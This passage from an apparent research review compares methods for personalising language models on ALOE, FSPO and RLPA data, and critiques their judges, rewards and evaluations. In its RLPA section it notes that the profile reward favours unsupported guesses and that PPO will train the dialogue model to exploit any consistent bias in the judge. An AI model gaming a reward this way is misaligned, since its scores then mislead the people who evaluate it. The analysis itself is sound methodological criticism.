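DPO may nevertheless have helped Qwen2 to adapt sooner. The first reply scored slightly lower after DPO than after SFT alone (4.05 against 4.12), but the fifth scored 4.93 against 4.53. The model passed 4.8 in the fourth turn with DPO and in the seventh without it. The two improvement rates are almost the same because the scale stops at 5, and Qwen2 scored 4.98 from the eighth turn onwards after DPO. The same limit affects OLMo, which scored above 4.8 from the fifth turn onwards, so its lower slope after DPO isn't good evidence that it adapted less.

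Wu and colleagues tried to correct for high starting scores with a normalised improvement rate. It rescales each curve so that the lowest-scoring turn becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then refits the line, so a small rise can produce as high a rate as a large one. Llama-3's normalised rate rose from 0.037 in the untrained model to 0.080 in the fully trained one, although the trained model's scores ranged only from 4.06 to 4.29. Reading the raw scores turn by turn is safer.

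All of this assumes that the user reveals little at the start and more later. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, reused the benchmark and found that its instructions hardly encourage the simulated user to reveal details gradually. They rewrote the instructions for their own tests, and they also put the complete test set at 74 cases, not 100. If a simulated Tom mentions the night shift, the children and his impatience in his opening message, a model can tailor its first reply to him, and later messages add little. A flat curve at a high level could then reflect real personalisation, so the slopes can't show how much of Llama-3's gain was only a change in manner.

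### Training on replies written without the hint

The copies trained on rejected replies serve as a control for style, because those replies were not deliberately personalised. Three of the four copies still scored well above the untrained models. Qwen2 gained 0.35 points, Llama-3 0.38 and OLMo 0.42, about half of what each gained from SFT on the preferred replies. Mistral gained nothing. For the three that improved, a large part of the benefit of SFT therefore seems to have come from learning to chat the way GPT-4o does. A seven-billion-parameter model from 2024 might have answered a friendly remark about bread with a numbered list. Training on almost any of GPT-4o's replies would make it more conversational, and the judge scores conversational replies higher for every user.

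The control doesn't cleanly separate style from personalisation. The rejected replies probably contain some adaptation to the user, because GPT-4o can match the tone of a message without any hint. The gap between the two kinds of training may also partly reflect brevity rather than personalisation, because the instructions for the preferred replies asked for concise answers, as the judge's rubric does.

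There is also a doubt about the coding data. The scores for SFT on preferred replies include it: they are identical, turn by turn, to those that Wu and colleagues list elsewhere for the mixture with CodeActInstruct. They don't state whether the copies trained on rejected replies had it too. This matters because the coding data had a surprisingly large effect on Qwen2, the one model for which they varied the mixture:

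| Data for SFT of Qwen2-7B | Average Alignment Level | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 3.81 | 0.254 |
| CodeActInstruct only | 3.40 | 0.228 |
| Preferred replies only | 4.37 | 0.097 |
| Preferred replies and CodeActInstruct | 4.57 | 0.089 |

If the copy trained on rejected replies had no coding data, its score should be compared with 4.37 instead of 4.57. The advantage of the preferred replies then shrinks from 0.41 points to 0.21, and imitating the rejected replies accounts for more than 60% of the gain from SFT. If that copy did have the coding data, imitating the rejected replies accounts for 46% of the gain.

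Training on the coding data alone made Qwen2's replies worse by 0.41 points, yet adding it to the preferred replies improved the result by 0.20, about as much as DPO added later. Wu and colleagues argue that coding data strengthens a model's ability to interact, because the run with only coding data had the highest improvement rate of the three. But the untrained model's rate was higher still, so the coding data seems to have mostly preserved an existing ability without adding to it. It may have helped in the mixture because a larger dataset means more updates over three passes. With only one result per mixture, chance could also account for part of the gain.

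A more direct test of personalisation would need no further training. The judge could score each reply twice, once against the persona of the user who received it and once against somebody else's. If training has only made a model more pleasant to talk to, its scores should rise equally against both personas. A larger rise against the user's own persona would be evidence that the model had tailored its replies to that user.

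### The same comparison in later work

Researchers have since trained newer models on ALOE's data with both methods, usually as baselines for their own systems. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* used Llama-3.2-3B, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* used Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1, and measured accuracy instead of Alignment Level. It also tested the model on ALOE-Unseen, where the model has to detect that a preference is missing, and on PrefEval, a separate benchmark in which an earlier conversation implies the preference that a later answer should reflect. The scales differ, so figures are comparable only within a row.

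| Model and test | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B on ALOE | 21.99 | 36.15 | 64.32 |
| Qwen3-4B on ALOE | 70.8 | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-4B on ALOE-Unseen | 34.7 | 45.8 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-4B on PrefEval | 61.9 | 72.1 | 72.2 |

DPO scored far above SFT with Llama-3.2-3B, but Zhao and colleagues found almost no difference between the two using Qwen2.5-3B and a stricter yes-or-no judge. The Qwen3-4B results are more informative because they compare the same model across different tests. SFT accounts for about a third of the improvement on ALOE, three quarters on ALOE-Unseen and nearly all of it on PrefEval. The DPO model in the first row may not have gone through SFT first, because *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* lists SFT and DPO as separate methods.

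DPO outperformed SFT in every row and for all four of the original models, though only slightly in two cases. That result seems fairly solid. The margin depends on the model and on what the test rewards, so the 10.0% average from the original experiment is a poor guide to what another model would gain.

### The human check

To find out whether GPT-4o's scores were reliable, Wu and colleagues asked three people to rate replies on the same scale from 1 to 5. Each rated 50 replies, five from every turn. Wu and colleagues then compared each person's ratings with GPT-4o's by Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

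$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. The average kappa was 0.789. If chance agreement were 30%, this would mean the raters agreed on about 85% of replies, which is high for a five-point scale.

So GPT-4o did roughly what a careful person would do with the same task, which was to read a description of an invented user and estimate how well a reply would suit that user. None of the three annotators rated replies to their own messages. If they and GPT-4o all assume that lively users want lively replies, they will agree just as closely even if that assumption is wrong. Testing it would require ratings from the people whose preferences the model is meant to meet.

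## FSPO: a million synthetic preferences tested on real people

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) to train a model on the preferences of simulated users, then asked real people to compare its replies with those of unpersonalised models. The model's prompt contains up to eight preference pairs that record a user's earlier choices. The model learns about the user from these pairs rather than from a free conversation, and answers a new question in a single turn.

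This setting is less natural than ALOE's because few people would fill in eight comparisons before asking a chatbot a question. The experiment still matters for multi-turn training because a judge model produced the labels by comparing replies, whereas ALOE constructs its labels, and because the people in the final test had their own preferences.

### Each user is a task

FSPO's approach comes from meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it can pick up a new one from a few examples. FSPO treats each user as one task. The paper's example is a family-minded 30-year-old man from California who would rather take his children to a museum at the weekend than go on a bar crawl. The prompt contains that choice and several others, followed by a request for a five-day trip to Mexico. Training raises the probability of a family holiday on the Riviera Maya relative to a tour of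 Cancún's nightlife. A user who had picked the bar crawl would probably have the opposite label on the Mexico pair, and the model can suit both users because their prompts contain different choices.

In symbols, training looks for

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{C,\,(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_u}\big[\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y_w,y_l\mid C)\big],$$

where $u$ is a randomly drawn user, $D_u$ is the set of that user's labelled pairs, $C$ is the few pairs that go into the prompt, and $(x,y_w,y_l)$ is a pair held out from $C$. Each time training returns to a user, it draws a new $C$. After training the parameters stay fixed, and a new user only has to supply some choices for the prompt.

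Eight two-way choices can distinguish at most $2^8=256$ kinds of user. Singh and colleagues think this limited information may help a model trained on simulated users work for real ones. That is plausible, because a real person's choice has the same form as a simulated user's, whereas a real person's messages may not read like GPT-4o's.

### A loss with a target

For the loss $\mathcal{L}_\theta$, Singh and colleagues used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO:

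$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big((\Delta_w-\Delta_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The $\Delta$s are the same log-ratios as in DPO, here computed with the user's choices in the prompt. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows, whereas IPO's loss reaches zero at a gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond that. Singh and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 0.005, which sets the target at 100, so gaps of 60 and 140 both give a loss of 1,600. Because the gap is summed over tokens, a target of 100 requires only a modest change in each token's probability. FSPO's replies average about 250 words, or perhaps 330 tokens, so the model reaches the target if each token of the preferred reply becomes about 16% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 14% less.

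*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPO to handle preferences that always go the same way. Suppose the reference model gives each of two replies half the time, and everyone prefers the first. DPO's best solution gives the first reply every time, however large $\beta$ is, so the penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect. IPO's best solution gives it 62% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 99% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1. The problem is common in stored data, because a preference that 80% of people share looks unanimous if the data contains only one person's choice.

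Their experiments used toy problems with three or four possible replies, not language models. But the argument fits FSPO, whose developers tried to make each user's labels as consistent as possible. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), IPO's drawback is that it sets the same target for every pair, so it separates the replies too much when the true difference between them is small and too little when it is large. IPO would give Tom's strong dislike of the chemistry lesson no more weight than his slight preference between two short answers.

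### Describing the user first

In an extended version of FSPO, the model writes a description of the user based on the choices in its prompt, then answers using both the choices and the description. Singh and colleagues trained this step by sampling descriptions from the model and marking as preferred the ones closer in meaning to the simulated user's actual persona. Because the model writes out its profile of the user, anyone can check it.

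One persona in the paper is a 53-year-old woman who travels widely, writes a popular travel blog and is interested in living in a van. From her choices, the model inferred that she values human connection, nature and sustainability over technology and possessions. This description omits her travel writing and adds an interest in nature that her persona doesn't mention. When she asked about volunteering, the model suggested community gardens, nature reserves and animal shelters. Singh and colleagues present this as a successful recovery of her characteristics, but both the description and the advice would fit a great many people.

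### From three traits to a labelled pair

The 1.378 million examples cover three tasks. In Reviews, the model writes reviews of films, books and the like in a user's style. In ELIX, short for "Explain Like I'm X", it explains topics at a user's level of education. In Roleplay, it answers everyday questions from users with detailed personas. The model tested on real people came from Roleplay, which has about 420,000 examples, 362,000 of them for training and development.

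A Roleplay persona starts from an age, a gender and a location, which a model expands into a sentence or two. GPT-4o then writes questions, some that anyone might ask and some that only people with a particular trait would ask. Singh and colleagues found that replies written for such brief personas were much alike, so they had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write a reply from each. For a question about a weekend in San Francisco, the viewpoints might centre on museums, a hike or a ten-course dinner. They drew replies from eleven models, from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to GPT-4o.

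A judge model then reads the persona and two of the replies and picks the one this user would prefer. Singh and colleagues had tried having it score each reply separately, but the scores were noisy and inaccurate. They showed the judge every pair twice, with the replies in opposite order, and dropped the pair if its choice changed. This filter removes labels that depend on position, but it also removes many close calls, so the training data contains few pairs where the user has only a weak preference.

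This procedure avoids a weakness of ALOE's labels. It doesn't favour either reply in a pair because of how it was written, so a reply that mentions the user's children unnecessarily can be rejected.

But a judge can't pick the right reply if the persona gives no reason to prefer one. In the 2026 version of the paper, Singh and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old woman from Asia who takes part in local festivals and tells stories about her family's heritage. She asks how to start a career in digital marketing. One reply recommends freelance work for small businesses and charities, and the other recommends building her own website or blog. Nothing in her persona favours either, so the model picks one at random and adds a detail to the persona that would lead a later judge to the same choice. Here, the detail is that she likes hands-on experience and contact with local communities.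 The model repeats this for other questions, and the judge then uses the finished persona to relabel all of her pairs.

Singh and colleagues also checked how often the simulated users disagreed with one another, and regenerated data when they disagreed too much, because a model can apply what it learns from one user to another only if their preferences have something in common.

### Coin flips before, consistency after

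To check the effect of the added details, Singh and colleagues measured the entropy of the labels:

$$H(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the share of judgements that favour one of the two replies. The entropy is 0 if the judgements always agree, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln 2=0.693$ nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) if they split evenly. Extending the personas lowered it from 0.64 to 0.13.

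If every pair were equally uncertain, an entropy of 0.64 would correspond to a split of about 66 to 34, and 0.13 to a split of 97 to 3. Even the 66 to 34 split may overstate how much the thin personas helped the judge. Ten tosses of a fair coin rarely split exactly five to five, so their measured entropy averages only 0.64. If the thin-persona figure rests on roughly ten judgements per pair, pure guessing would produce the same value.

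Under the IPO loss, if a share $q$ of the labels favours the first reply and the rest favour the second, the gap that minimises the average loss is $(2q-1)$ times the target. With a target of 100, the gap is 32 when the labels split 66 to 34, 94 when they split 97 to 3, and zero when they are random. Many of ALOE's personas must also leave it unclear which reply the user would prefer. ALOE's labels don't show this ambiguity because ALOE constructs them without asking a judge to choose between replies.

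The added details improve consistency, but they don't describe a real person. The 22-year-old's preference for working with local businesses over keeping a blog comes from a random choice, not from a survey or interview. Low entropy means that the judge gives consistent answers about her, which it could do whether or not such a woman existed. Singh and colleagues reasonably argue that the randomness makes stereotypes less likely, since it allows personas that a language model wouldn't come up with by itself. But random choices, like ALOE's random pairing of facts and traits, lose the connections between real people's tastes. A finished persona can combine an interest in Feng Shui with a preference for substance over presentation simply because each was chosen at random.

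This hurts less when the added details are broad. "She likes hands-on experience" affects answers about careers, holidays and hobbies, so a model can infer it from one choice and use it in another, whereas "She is concerned about fast food" is of little use outside questions about food.

### Results with simulated users

Singh and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in the same two stages as ALOE, first SFT on the preferred replies and then IPO, with one pass over the data in each. The prompt included the user's choices in both stages. For the test, GPT-4o read the personas of 1,500 simulated users and chose between each model's reply and that of the untrained base model. The researchers again left out comparisons in which the order of the replies changed the result.

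| Method | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|
| Base model, with the user's choices in the prompt | 63.2% |
| SFT, with the user's choices in the prompt | 62.8% |
| SFT and IPO, without the user's choices | 72.4% |
| FSPO (SFT and IPO, with the user's choices) | 82.6% |
| FSPO, describing the user first | 90.3% |
| Base model, with the true persona in the prompt | 90.9% |

Preference training that ignored the user beat SFT that took the user into account by almost ten points, and it accounts for more than two thirds of FSPO's lead over the base model. The judge evidently gives a good deal of credit for qualities unrelated to the individual, which its instructions allow because they cover the quality of the reply as well as its fit to the description. The labels came from a judge with a similar task, so a model trained with IPO could learn to produce the replies such a judge generally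 rates highly and score well for every user. If win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model, FSPO would beat the unpersonalised version in about 64% of direct comparisons, which is a better estimate than 82.6% of what the eight choices added.

SFT gave no improvement over prompting, and the IPO stage then added 19.8 points. In ALOE, SFT produced about half of the gain or more. One likely reason for the difference is that ALOE's preferred replies came from GPT-4o, so a weaker model could improve by copying them. FSPO's preferred replies were the better of two from a mixture of models, some no stronger than the student, and most of their information was in how they differed from the rejected replies. The learning rate may also have been too low for SFT to change the model much. Singh and colleagues recommend $10^{-7}$, the lowest value they tried and a hundredth of the rate in ALOE.

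FSPO's win rate rose with the number of choices in the prompt, from 65.7% with one choice to 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. With four choices or fewer, it was therefore no better than the unpersonalised model. A system that starts out knowing nothing about its user might do best to ignore the first few choices, or at least give them little weight.

The last two rows of the table have nearly the same score. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can recover a user's persona from eight choices, but that doesn't follow. The base model that was given the true persona had no further training, whereas FSPO had already gained a lot from general preference training. FSPO could reach the same score by inferring a less accurate persona but giving better answers overall. A fair test would also give the true persona to the IPO-trained model.

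The 87% average in the paper's abstract covers all three tasks, some of which are much easier than Roleplay. On the easier version of ELIX, FSPO won 97.8% of comparisons, but the base model already won 92.4% when its prompt included a few of the user's choices.

### The same data in other hands

A second team, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), reused the Roleplay data in *POPI* with far less success. They started from the same base model, put the same number of choices in the prompt and also used GPT-4o as the judge.

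| Method on Roleplay | Singh and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with eight choices in the prompt | 63.2% | 35.3% |
| Preference training, with eight choices in the prompt | 82.6% | 38.7% |
| Preference training, with a written description of the user | 90.3% | 70.1% |

The middle row isn't an exact replication, because Chen and colleagues used DPO instead of IPO and trained on 20,000 examples. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since FSPO still won 70.1% of comparisons when trained on a tenth of its data. The first row involves no training, yet its results lie on opposite sides of 50%.

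The filter for unstable judgements can't explain it either. Chen and colleagues randomised the order of the replies and kept every comparison. When a judge simply picks the first reply, each model wins half the time, which pulls the result towards 50%. Removing those comparisons moves a win rate further from 50%, but it can't turn a clear loss into a win. The prompt wording and the choice of test questions are more likely causes, and neither should matter so much if the result is robust.

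Chen and colleagues blame the data. The eight choices cover many topics, and few have much to do with the new question, so they add more noise than guidance. This is what one would expect if many of the users' tastes were set independently at random. In their experiment, DPO made the model better at telling preferred replies from rejected ones (65.3%, up from 53.1% with prompting alone), but the replies it wrote still lost to the base model's.

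Both teams found that a written description helps. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model to write it, using online RL with a reward that increased the more the description helped the reply model separate the preferred reply from the rejected one. The descriptions for Roleplay averaged 200 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the choices themselves. Much of a short description's value may come from leaving out the details of eight unrelated questions.

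### Fifty real people

For the human study, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 participants, split evenly across genders and continents, through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each participant answered two pages of questions by choosing between two replies to each question. The nine choices on the first page gave the model examples of what the participant liked. The second page had 11 new questions, each with a personalised reply from FSPO and a reply from a competing model, in random order. Participants preferred FSPO's reply 68.2% of the time against the base model, and 72.3% of the time against a model that had only had SFT on the varied replies in the dataset. An earlier version of the study, with 25 participants, had a similar result of 71.2% against the base model.

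If all 50 people compared FSPO with the base model on all 11 questions, they made 550 choices. Treating those choices as independent gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. The real margin is wider because each person answered several questions and everyone saw similar questions, but the interval is unlikely to include 50%.

With simulated users, FSPO's win rate against the base model was 82.6%. On the Bradley-Terry reward scale, its advantage with real people was about half as large (0.76 against 1.56). The judge's score therefore correctly showed that FSPO was better, but was a poor guide to how much better. Part of the drop may come from stricter conditions in the human study. Singh and colleagues instructed the base model to write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, as FSPO did, and made sure both replies offered the same number of views. These controls were sensible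 because people might otherwise have chosen by length or layout.

But neither competitor in the study had been through preference training without personalisation, even though that method won 72.4% of comparisons with simulated users. Participants may have liked FSPO's replies because the replies suited them personally or because they were better for anyone. Participants were asked to choose based on both their individual preferences and helpfulness, so their choices don't separate the two explanations.

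Singh and colleagues could have separated them by showing each participant two replies from the same trained model, one based on the participant's own choices and one on someone else's. They had already prepared replies for every selection a participant could make.

The choice of questions also limits what the study shows. Singh and colleagues used each participant's age group, gender and continent to help choose short requests for recommendations, such as a good podcast or something to do at the weekend, and avoided questions about values and politics. Participants couldn't ask a follow-up question, correct a wrong assumption or return a week later in a different mood. The result is good evidence that training on invented users can produce replies that real people prefer in this setting, but much weaker evidence about Tom, who wants help with an unfinished loaf and reveals what he wants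 by complaining about the first answer.

### Predicting choices in PRISM

In an appendix, Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO on PRISM, a dataset in which real people rated chatbot replies, often on contested subjects. They used FSPO as a reward model, counting a prediction as correct if the model assigned a higher likelihood to the reply that the person had preferred. It predicted 82.8% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 61.7% for unpersonalised IPO. They didn't test replies written by FSPO because PRISM's survey contains too little about each participant for a judge to evaluate such replies.

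This compares personalised and unpersonalised preference training on real people's choices, which the human study did not do, and the 21-point gap is large. It also covers the value-laden questions that Roleplay leaves out. But the appendix describes running the method on PRISM, which presumably means training on its human labels. If so, the result supports learning from a user's earlier choices but does not show whether a million synthetic preferences can replace real ones.

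## RLPA: reinforcement learning in live conversation with a simulated user

Training on ALOE's stored conversations doesn't include user responses to the model's own replies. In Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Alignment (RLPA), Zhao and colleagues kept ALOE's training personas but replaced the stored replies with live conversations, in which a simulated user answers whatever the model writes.

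### Practising on a new online friend

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, plays the user. Its instructions are to act as someone who has just accepted a stranger's friend request on social media. In the test, the user's first message is always "Hello". Each later message can reveal at most 15% of the persona, can be at most three sentences long and cannot introduce a new topic. The user is cool at first, warms up gradually, and objects if the other speaker is repetitive or flattering. A simulated Tom would mention his night shifts only when the conversation gave him a reason to.

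RLPA trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters. At every turn, the model first fills in a profile of the user with ten fields, such as age, occupation, interests and family background, then writes a reply to suit that profile. The simulated user answers, and the conversation continues for up to ten turns. One reward scores the profile and another scores the reply, each between 0 and 1, and PPO updates the model to increase the total. Because later rewards count too, the model can increase its total by asking a question whose answer improves the next profile.

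### The reward for a correct profile

Before training, GPT-4o-mini converted each ALOE persona into the same ten-field form. The profile reward compares the two forms:

$$R_t^{\text{profile}}=\frac{2\,|\hat P_t\cap P|}{|\hat P_t|+|P|},$$

where $P$ is the set of true entries, $\hat P_t$ is the set the model has written at turn $t$, and the numerator counts the entries that match in meaning. This is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's entries that are right) with recall (the share of the true entries that the model has found).

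Suppose Tom's form has 12 entries. After a few messages the model has written five: he bakes, he is a nurse, he has two small children, he is impatient, and he lives in the countryside. The last is wrong, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/12, and the reward is $2\times4/(5+12)=0.47$.

This formula encourages guessing. If $m$ entries match so far, adding one more that has probability $p$ of being right raises the expected reward whenever

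$$p>\frac{m}{|\hat P_t|+|P|},$$

which is half the current reward. In Tom's case any guess with a better than 24% chance is worth making. At the start of the conversation, when no entry matches, even a wild guess is worth making. The model's instructions tell it to leave a field blank if the user hasn't mentioned the subject, but the reward pushes the other way. It favours exactly the unsupported guesses that ALOE's restricted hint was supposed to prevent.

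Converting the personas adds to the problem. If a persona did not include a detail such as marital status, GPT-4o-mini had to invent a plausible value. Plausible values are typical ones, so a model can earn reward by learning which stereotypes GPT-4o-mini uses to fill the gaps.

Still, the profiles improve as the conversation goes on. In a separate test over 70 turns, the trained model's profile score rose from 9.26 out of 100 at the first turn to 52.54 at the fiftieth, close to the maximum possible given what the user had revealed. This is good evidence that the model learns about the user, since its training conversations had lasted no more than ten turns.

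Counting the matches also requires a language model, because "works nights on a ward" and "nurse" may or may not be the same entry. Zhao and colleagues name GPT-4o-mini as their reward model, but in their own test of this task it gave the exact count 35% of the time and was off by more than one in about a third of cases. GPT-4.1-mini gave the exact count 75% of the time. If the judge counted two matches for Tom instead of four, the reward would drop from 0.47 to 0.24. Random errors mostly average out over thousands of conversations, but PPO will train the dialogue model to exploit any consistent bias.

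### The reward for a reply worth answering

For the response reward, the judge model imagines being the user on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and decides whether to carry on chatting after reading the reply. The reply must pass five yes-or-no criteria: it has to be natural, relevant to the user's interests and needs, logical, engaging and informative. The reward is their product:

$$R_t^{\text{response}}=N\cdot R\cdot L\cdot G\cdot F .$$

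Each factor is 0 or 1, so a reply that narrowly misses one criterion receives zero, the same as one that fails all five. A reply with an independent 90% chance of passing each criterion would earn the reward only 59% of the time.

Only relevance depends on the user. The judge's instructions define a natural reply as brief and conversational, whoever receives it. In one of their examples, a keen cook's soufflé has failed, and the reply explains how badly beaten egg whites or rough mixing could have caused this. The correct score is 0 because the reply reads more like an instructional article than a chat. Ines, who likes to know why her bread is flat, would probably have liked a similar explanation about yeast.

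### The comparison with stored data

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on ALOE's stored data with SFT and with DPO. They tested every version on ALOE's test personas and on an extended set taken from PersonaChat, an older dataset. The personas in the extended set include kinds of attributes that the training forms didn't have.

| Method | Original ALOE test | Unseen attribute types |
|---|---|---|
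| Untrained model | 7.97 | 1.78 |
| SFT | 44.32 | 24.38 |
| DPO | 45.27 | 27.26 |
| RLPA | 73.38 | 52.74 |

These figures are the percentage of replies that GPT-4o, given the persona, scored 1 rather than 0 on the question about carrying on chatting. They aren't comparable to Alignment Levels on ALOE's scale from 1 to 5. An adequate but dull reply might get a 3 from ALOE's judge and a 0 here, which helps to explain how an untrained model can score 8 out of 100. The figure of 45.27 for DPO on the original test also seems to be a mistake, because the ten turn-by-turn scores average 49.87, so DPO's lead over SFT was about five and a half points.

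The table compares alternative methods, not successive stages of training. Zhao and colleagues describe RLPA as fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model, and they mention no SFT checkpoint for DPO or RLPA in their account of the methods or their list of settings. ALOE's figures showed what DPO added after SFT, whereas these show the results of each method, apparently from the same starting point. They don't show how much online RL would add to a model already trained with SFT and DPO.

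Live practice is not the only difference between the rows. RLPA's model writes a profile before each reply, and ALOE's stored replies contain no such step. Zhao and colleagues also changed ALOE's settings for SFT and DPO, running SFT for one epoch instead of three and setting DPO's $\beta$ to 0.01 instead of 0.9. Most importantly, they gave the judge in the test the same instructions they had used for the response reward in training. RLPA was therefore trained on the test's own criteria, whereas SFT and DPO learned from replies that GPT-4o had written for a different purpose. Telling the untrained model to criticise and rewrite each of its replies was enough to bring it to 52.43 on the original test, ahead of both SFT and DPO.

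### Where the lead comes from

The scores at individual turns of the original test show performance more precisely. GPT-4o was not trained here, only prompted to criticise and rewrite its replies.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.70 | 24.32 | 59.46 | 55.41 |
| DPO | 6.76 | 14.86 | 70.27 | 52.70 |
| RLPA | 62.16 | 68.92 | 72.97 | 79.73 |
| GPT-4o | 13.51 | 40.54 | 89.19 | 77.03 |

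Every user's first message is only "Hello", so RLPA's lead of more than 55 points at the first turn can't come from personalisation. Its model has learned to open a chat in a way this judge scores highly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far more capable model, scored 0 at the first turn and about 96 at the seventh. Nearly half of RLPA's total lead over DPO comes from the first two turns.

By the fifth turn, RLPA's lead over DPO had almost disappeared. RLPA scored 72.97 on the original test and DPO scored 70.27, a difference of two of the 74 test users. On the extended test, DPO was slightly ahead, with 53.42 against 52.05. By the tenth turn of the extended test, DPO had fallen to 23.29 while RLPA had risen to 67.12. SFT peaked at about the same time as DPO, but on the original test it lost only four points afterwards.

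The decline is probably due to distribution shift, in which the conversations a model has in use drift away from the ones it trained on. A small model's second reply differs a little from the GPT-4o replies in ALOE's histories, so the user's answer differs too, and by the eighth turn the model is continuing a conversation unlike any in its data. If a model has a 10% chance of writing a poor reply at each turn and always recovers at once, it will write one poor reply in ten turns on average. If every later reply is also poor after the first poor one, the average is about four. A model can learn some recovery from ALOE's histories, but only from GPT-4o's weaker replies. RLPA's model trains on conversations that continue from its own poor replies. If it asks the same thing twice, the simulated user tells it so, and it gets no reward for that turn.

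Distribution shift can't be the whole explanation, because models with no training on stored conversations declined too. The untrained Qwen2.5-3B that rewrote its own replies fell from 77.03 at the fifth turn to 50.00 at the tenth, and GPT-4o's score also fell somewhat. Later turns may be harder with a simulated user who is instructed to complain about repetition. But a model can learn to handle such a user by training with one, and RLPA was the only version of Qwen2.5-3B whose scores kept rising.

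### When the user changes

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the user's persona at the sixth turn of the conversation. DPO's score fell from 71.62 to 25.68 and recovered little. RLPA's score dipped to 70.27 and reached 82.43 by the ninth turn. They take this as evidence that RLPA detects and adapts to a change in the user.

The dip looks too small for that. Without any change of persona, RLPA scored 74.32 at the sixth turn, so the change lost it about three users out of 74. By then the simulated user had written only one message under the new persona, containing at most 15% of the persona's details. If RLPA's replies depended heavily on the old profile, its score should have fallen further. Perhaps RLPA's model responds mainly to the latest message, in a friendly tone that suits most people. That would be a useful skill, and DPO's collapse suggests that training on stored data didn't teach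 it, but it differs from revising a profile. Scoring the written profile before and after the change would distinguish the two explanations.

### Which reward did the work

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of removing each reward. On the original test, the model trained with only the profile reward averaged 45.54, the one trained with only the response reward averaged 66.19, and the one trained with both averaged 73.38. The response reward alone therefore produced almost 90% of the total improvement over the untrained model, and adding the profile reward contributed another seven points.

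The averages don't show how the two rewards complement each other. During training, the judge scores the reply against the profile that the model has inferred, not against the true persona. If the model wrongly infers that Tom is a retired sailor and chats engagingly about the sea, the reply can pass the comparison with the profile, and only the profile reward penalises the mistake.

Training on the profile reward alone improved the replies surprisingly much. Part of the reason may be that a model rewarded for filling in a user profile learns to draw people out, and the judge favours replies that ask questions. Another part may come from the instructions rather than the training, because RLPA's model works from a long set of instructions that ask for a natural, conversational reply in Chinese, while the untrained model in the table had no added instructions. Running the untrained model with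 RLPA's instructions would have been an easy way to settle this.

### The claim to beat GPT-4o

The results don't support the claim that RLPA surpasses GPT-4o, which Zhao and colleagues still make in the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version. GPT-4o scored 74.59 on the original test and 54.66 on the extended one, against RLPA's 73.38 and 52.74, and it led from the third turn to the ninth on both. RLPA was better at the start and at the very end. Its scores also rose more steadily, which improves its results on the paper's other two measures. Coming this close is impressive for a model with three billion parameters, but unlike GPT-4o, it had trained for the test.

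The weakest part of the design is its dependence on one small model. GPT-4o-mini plays the user in both training and testing. It also scores the replies in training, while a larger model from the same family scores them in the test. A habit that these models score highly but people find irritating would therefore raise both the training reward and the test score. Human annotators agreed with the response reward on 87% of 300 replies, but they applied the same five criteria and judged on behalf of invented users. The paper reports no conversations between the trained model and real people. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, which also applies online RL to ALOE's data, at least uses different model families for its training rewards (Qwen) and its test scores (GPT).

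### One simulator for every stage

A fairer comparison would give offline and online training the same simulated user and the same reward. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for a related problem, in which users don't yet know what they want. Its simulated user has a tree of wishes for a piece of work, running from general to specific. For example, a story should include an animal, which should be a pet, which should be a cat. At first the user is aware of only a few general wishes. Asking "What kind of pet?" doesn't help, because the user hasn't yet realised that it should be a cat. The user realises this, and can ask for a cat, only after the model asks whether the pet should be a cat or shows a draft with a cat in it.

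The reward for a reply is the number of wishes it uncovers, minus a penalty for length:

$$R(r_t)=|I_{t+1}|-|I_t|-\min\big(\lambda\max(0,\,n_t-\tau),\,1\big).$$

Here $I_t$ is the set of wishes the user has discovered by turn $t$, and $n_t$ is the length of the reply in tokens. For the offline data, $\tau$ was 250 and $\lambda$ was 0.001, so a reply of 650 tokens that uncovered two wishes scored $2-0.4=1.6$.

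Kim and colleagues made the offline data by having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, the latter instructed to explore the user's wishes, each write a reply at every turn. The reply with the higher reward became the preferred one and continued the conversation. They used the resulting conversations for SFT and the reply pairs for DPO. For online RL, they continued training the resulting model with GRPO on the simulator's reward. The scores below give the share of wishes that Qwen3-8B uncovered after five turns of conversation, excluding wishes that every model or no model found.

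| Training | Stories | News articles | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the same instructions | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| SFT | 34.9 | 41.6 | 48.9 |
| DPO | 42.6 | 42.2 | 46.9 |
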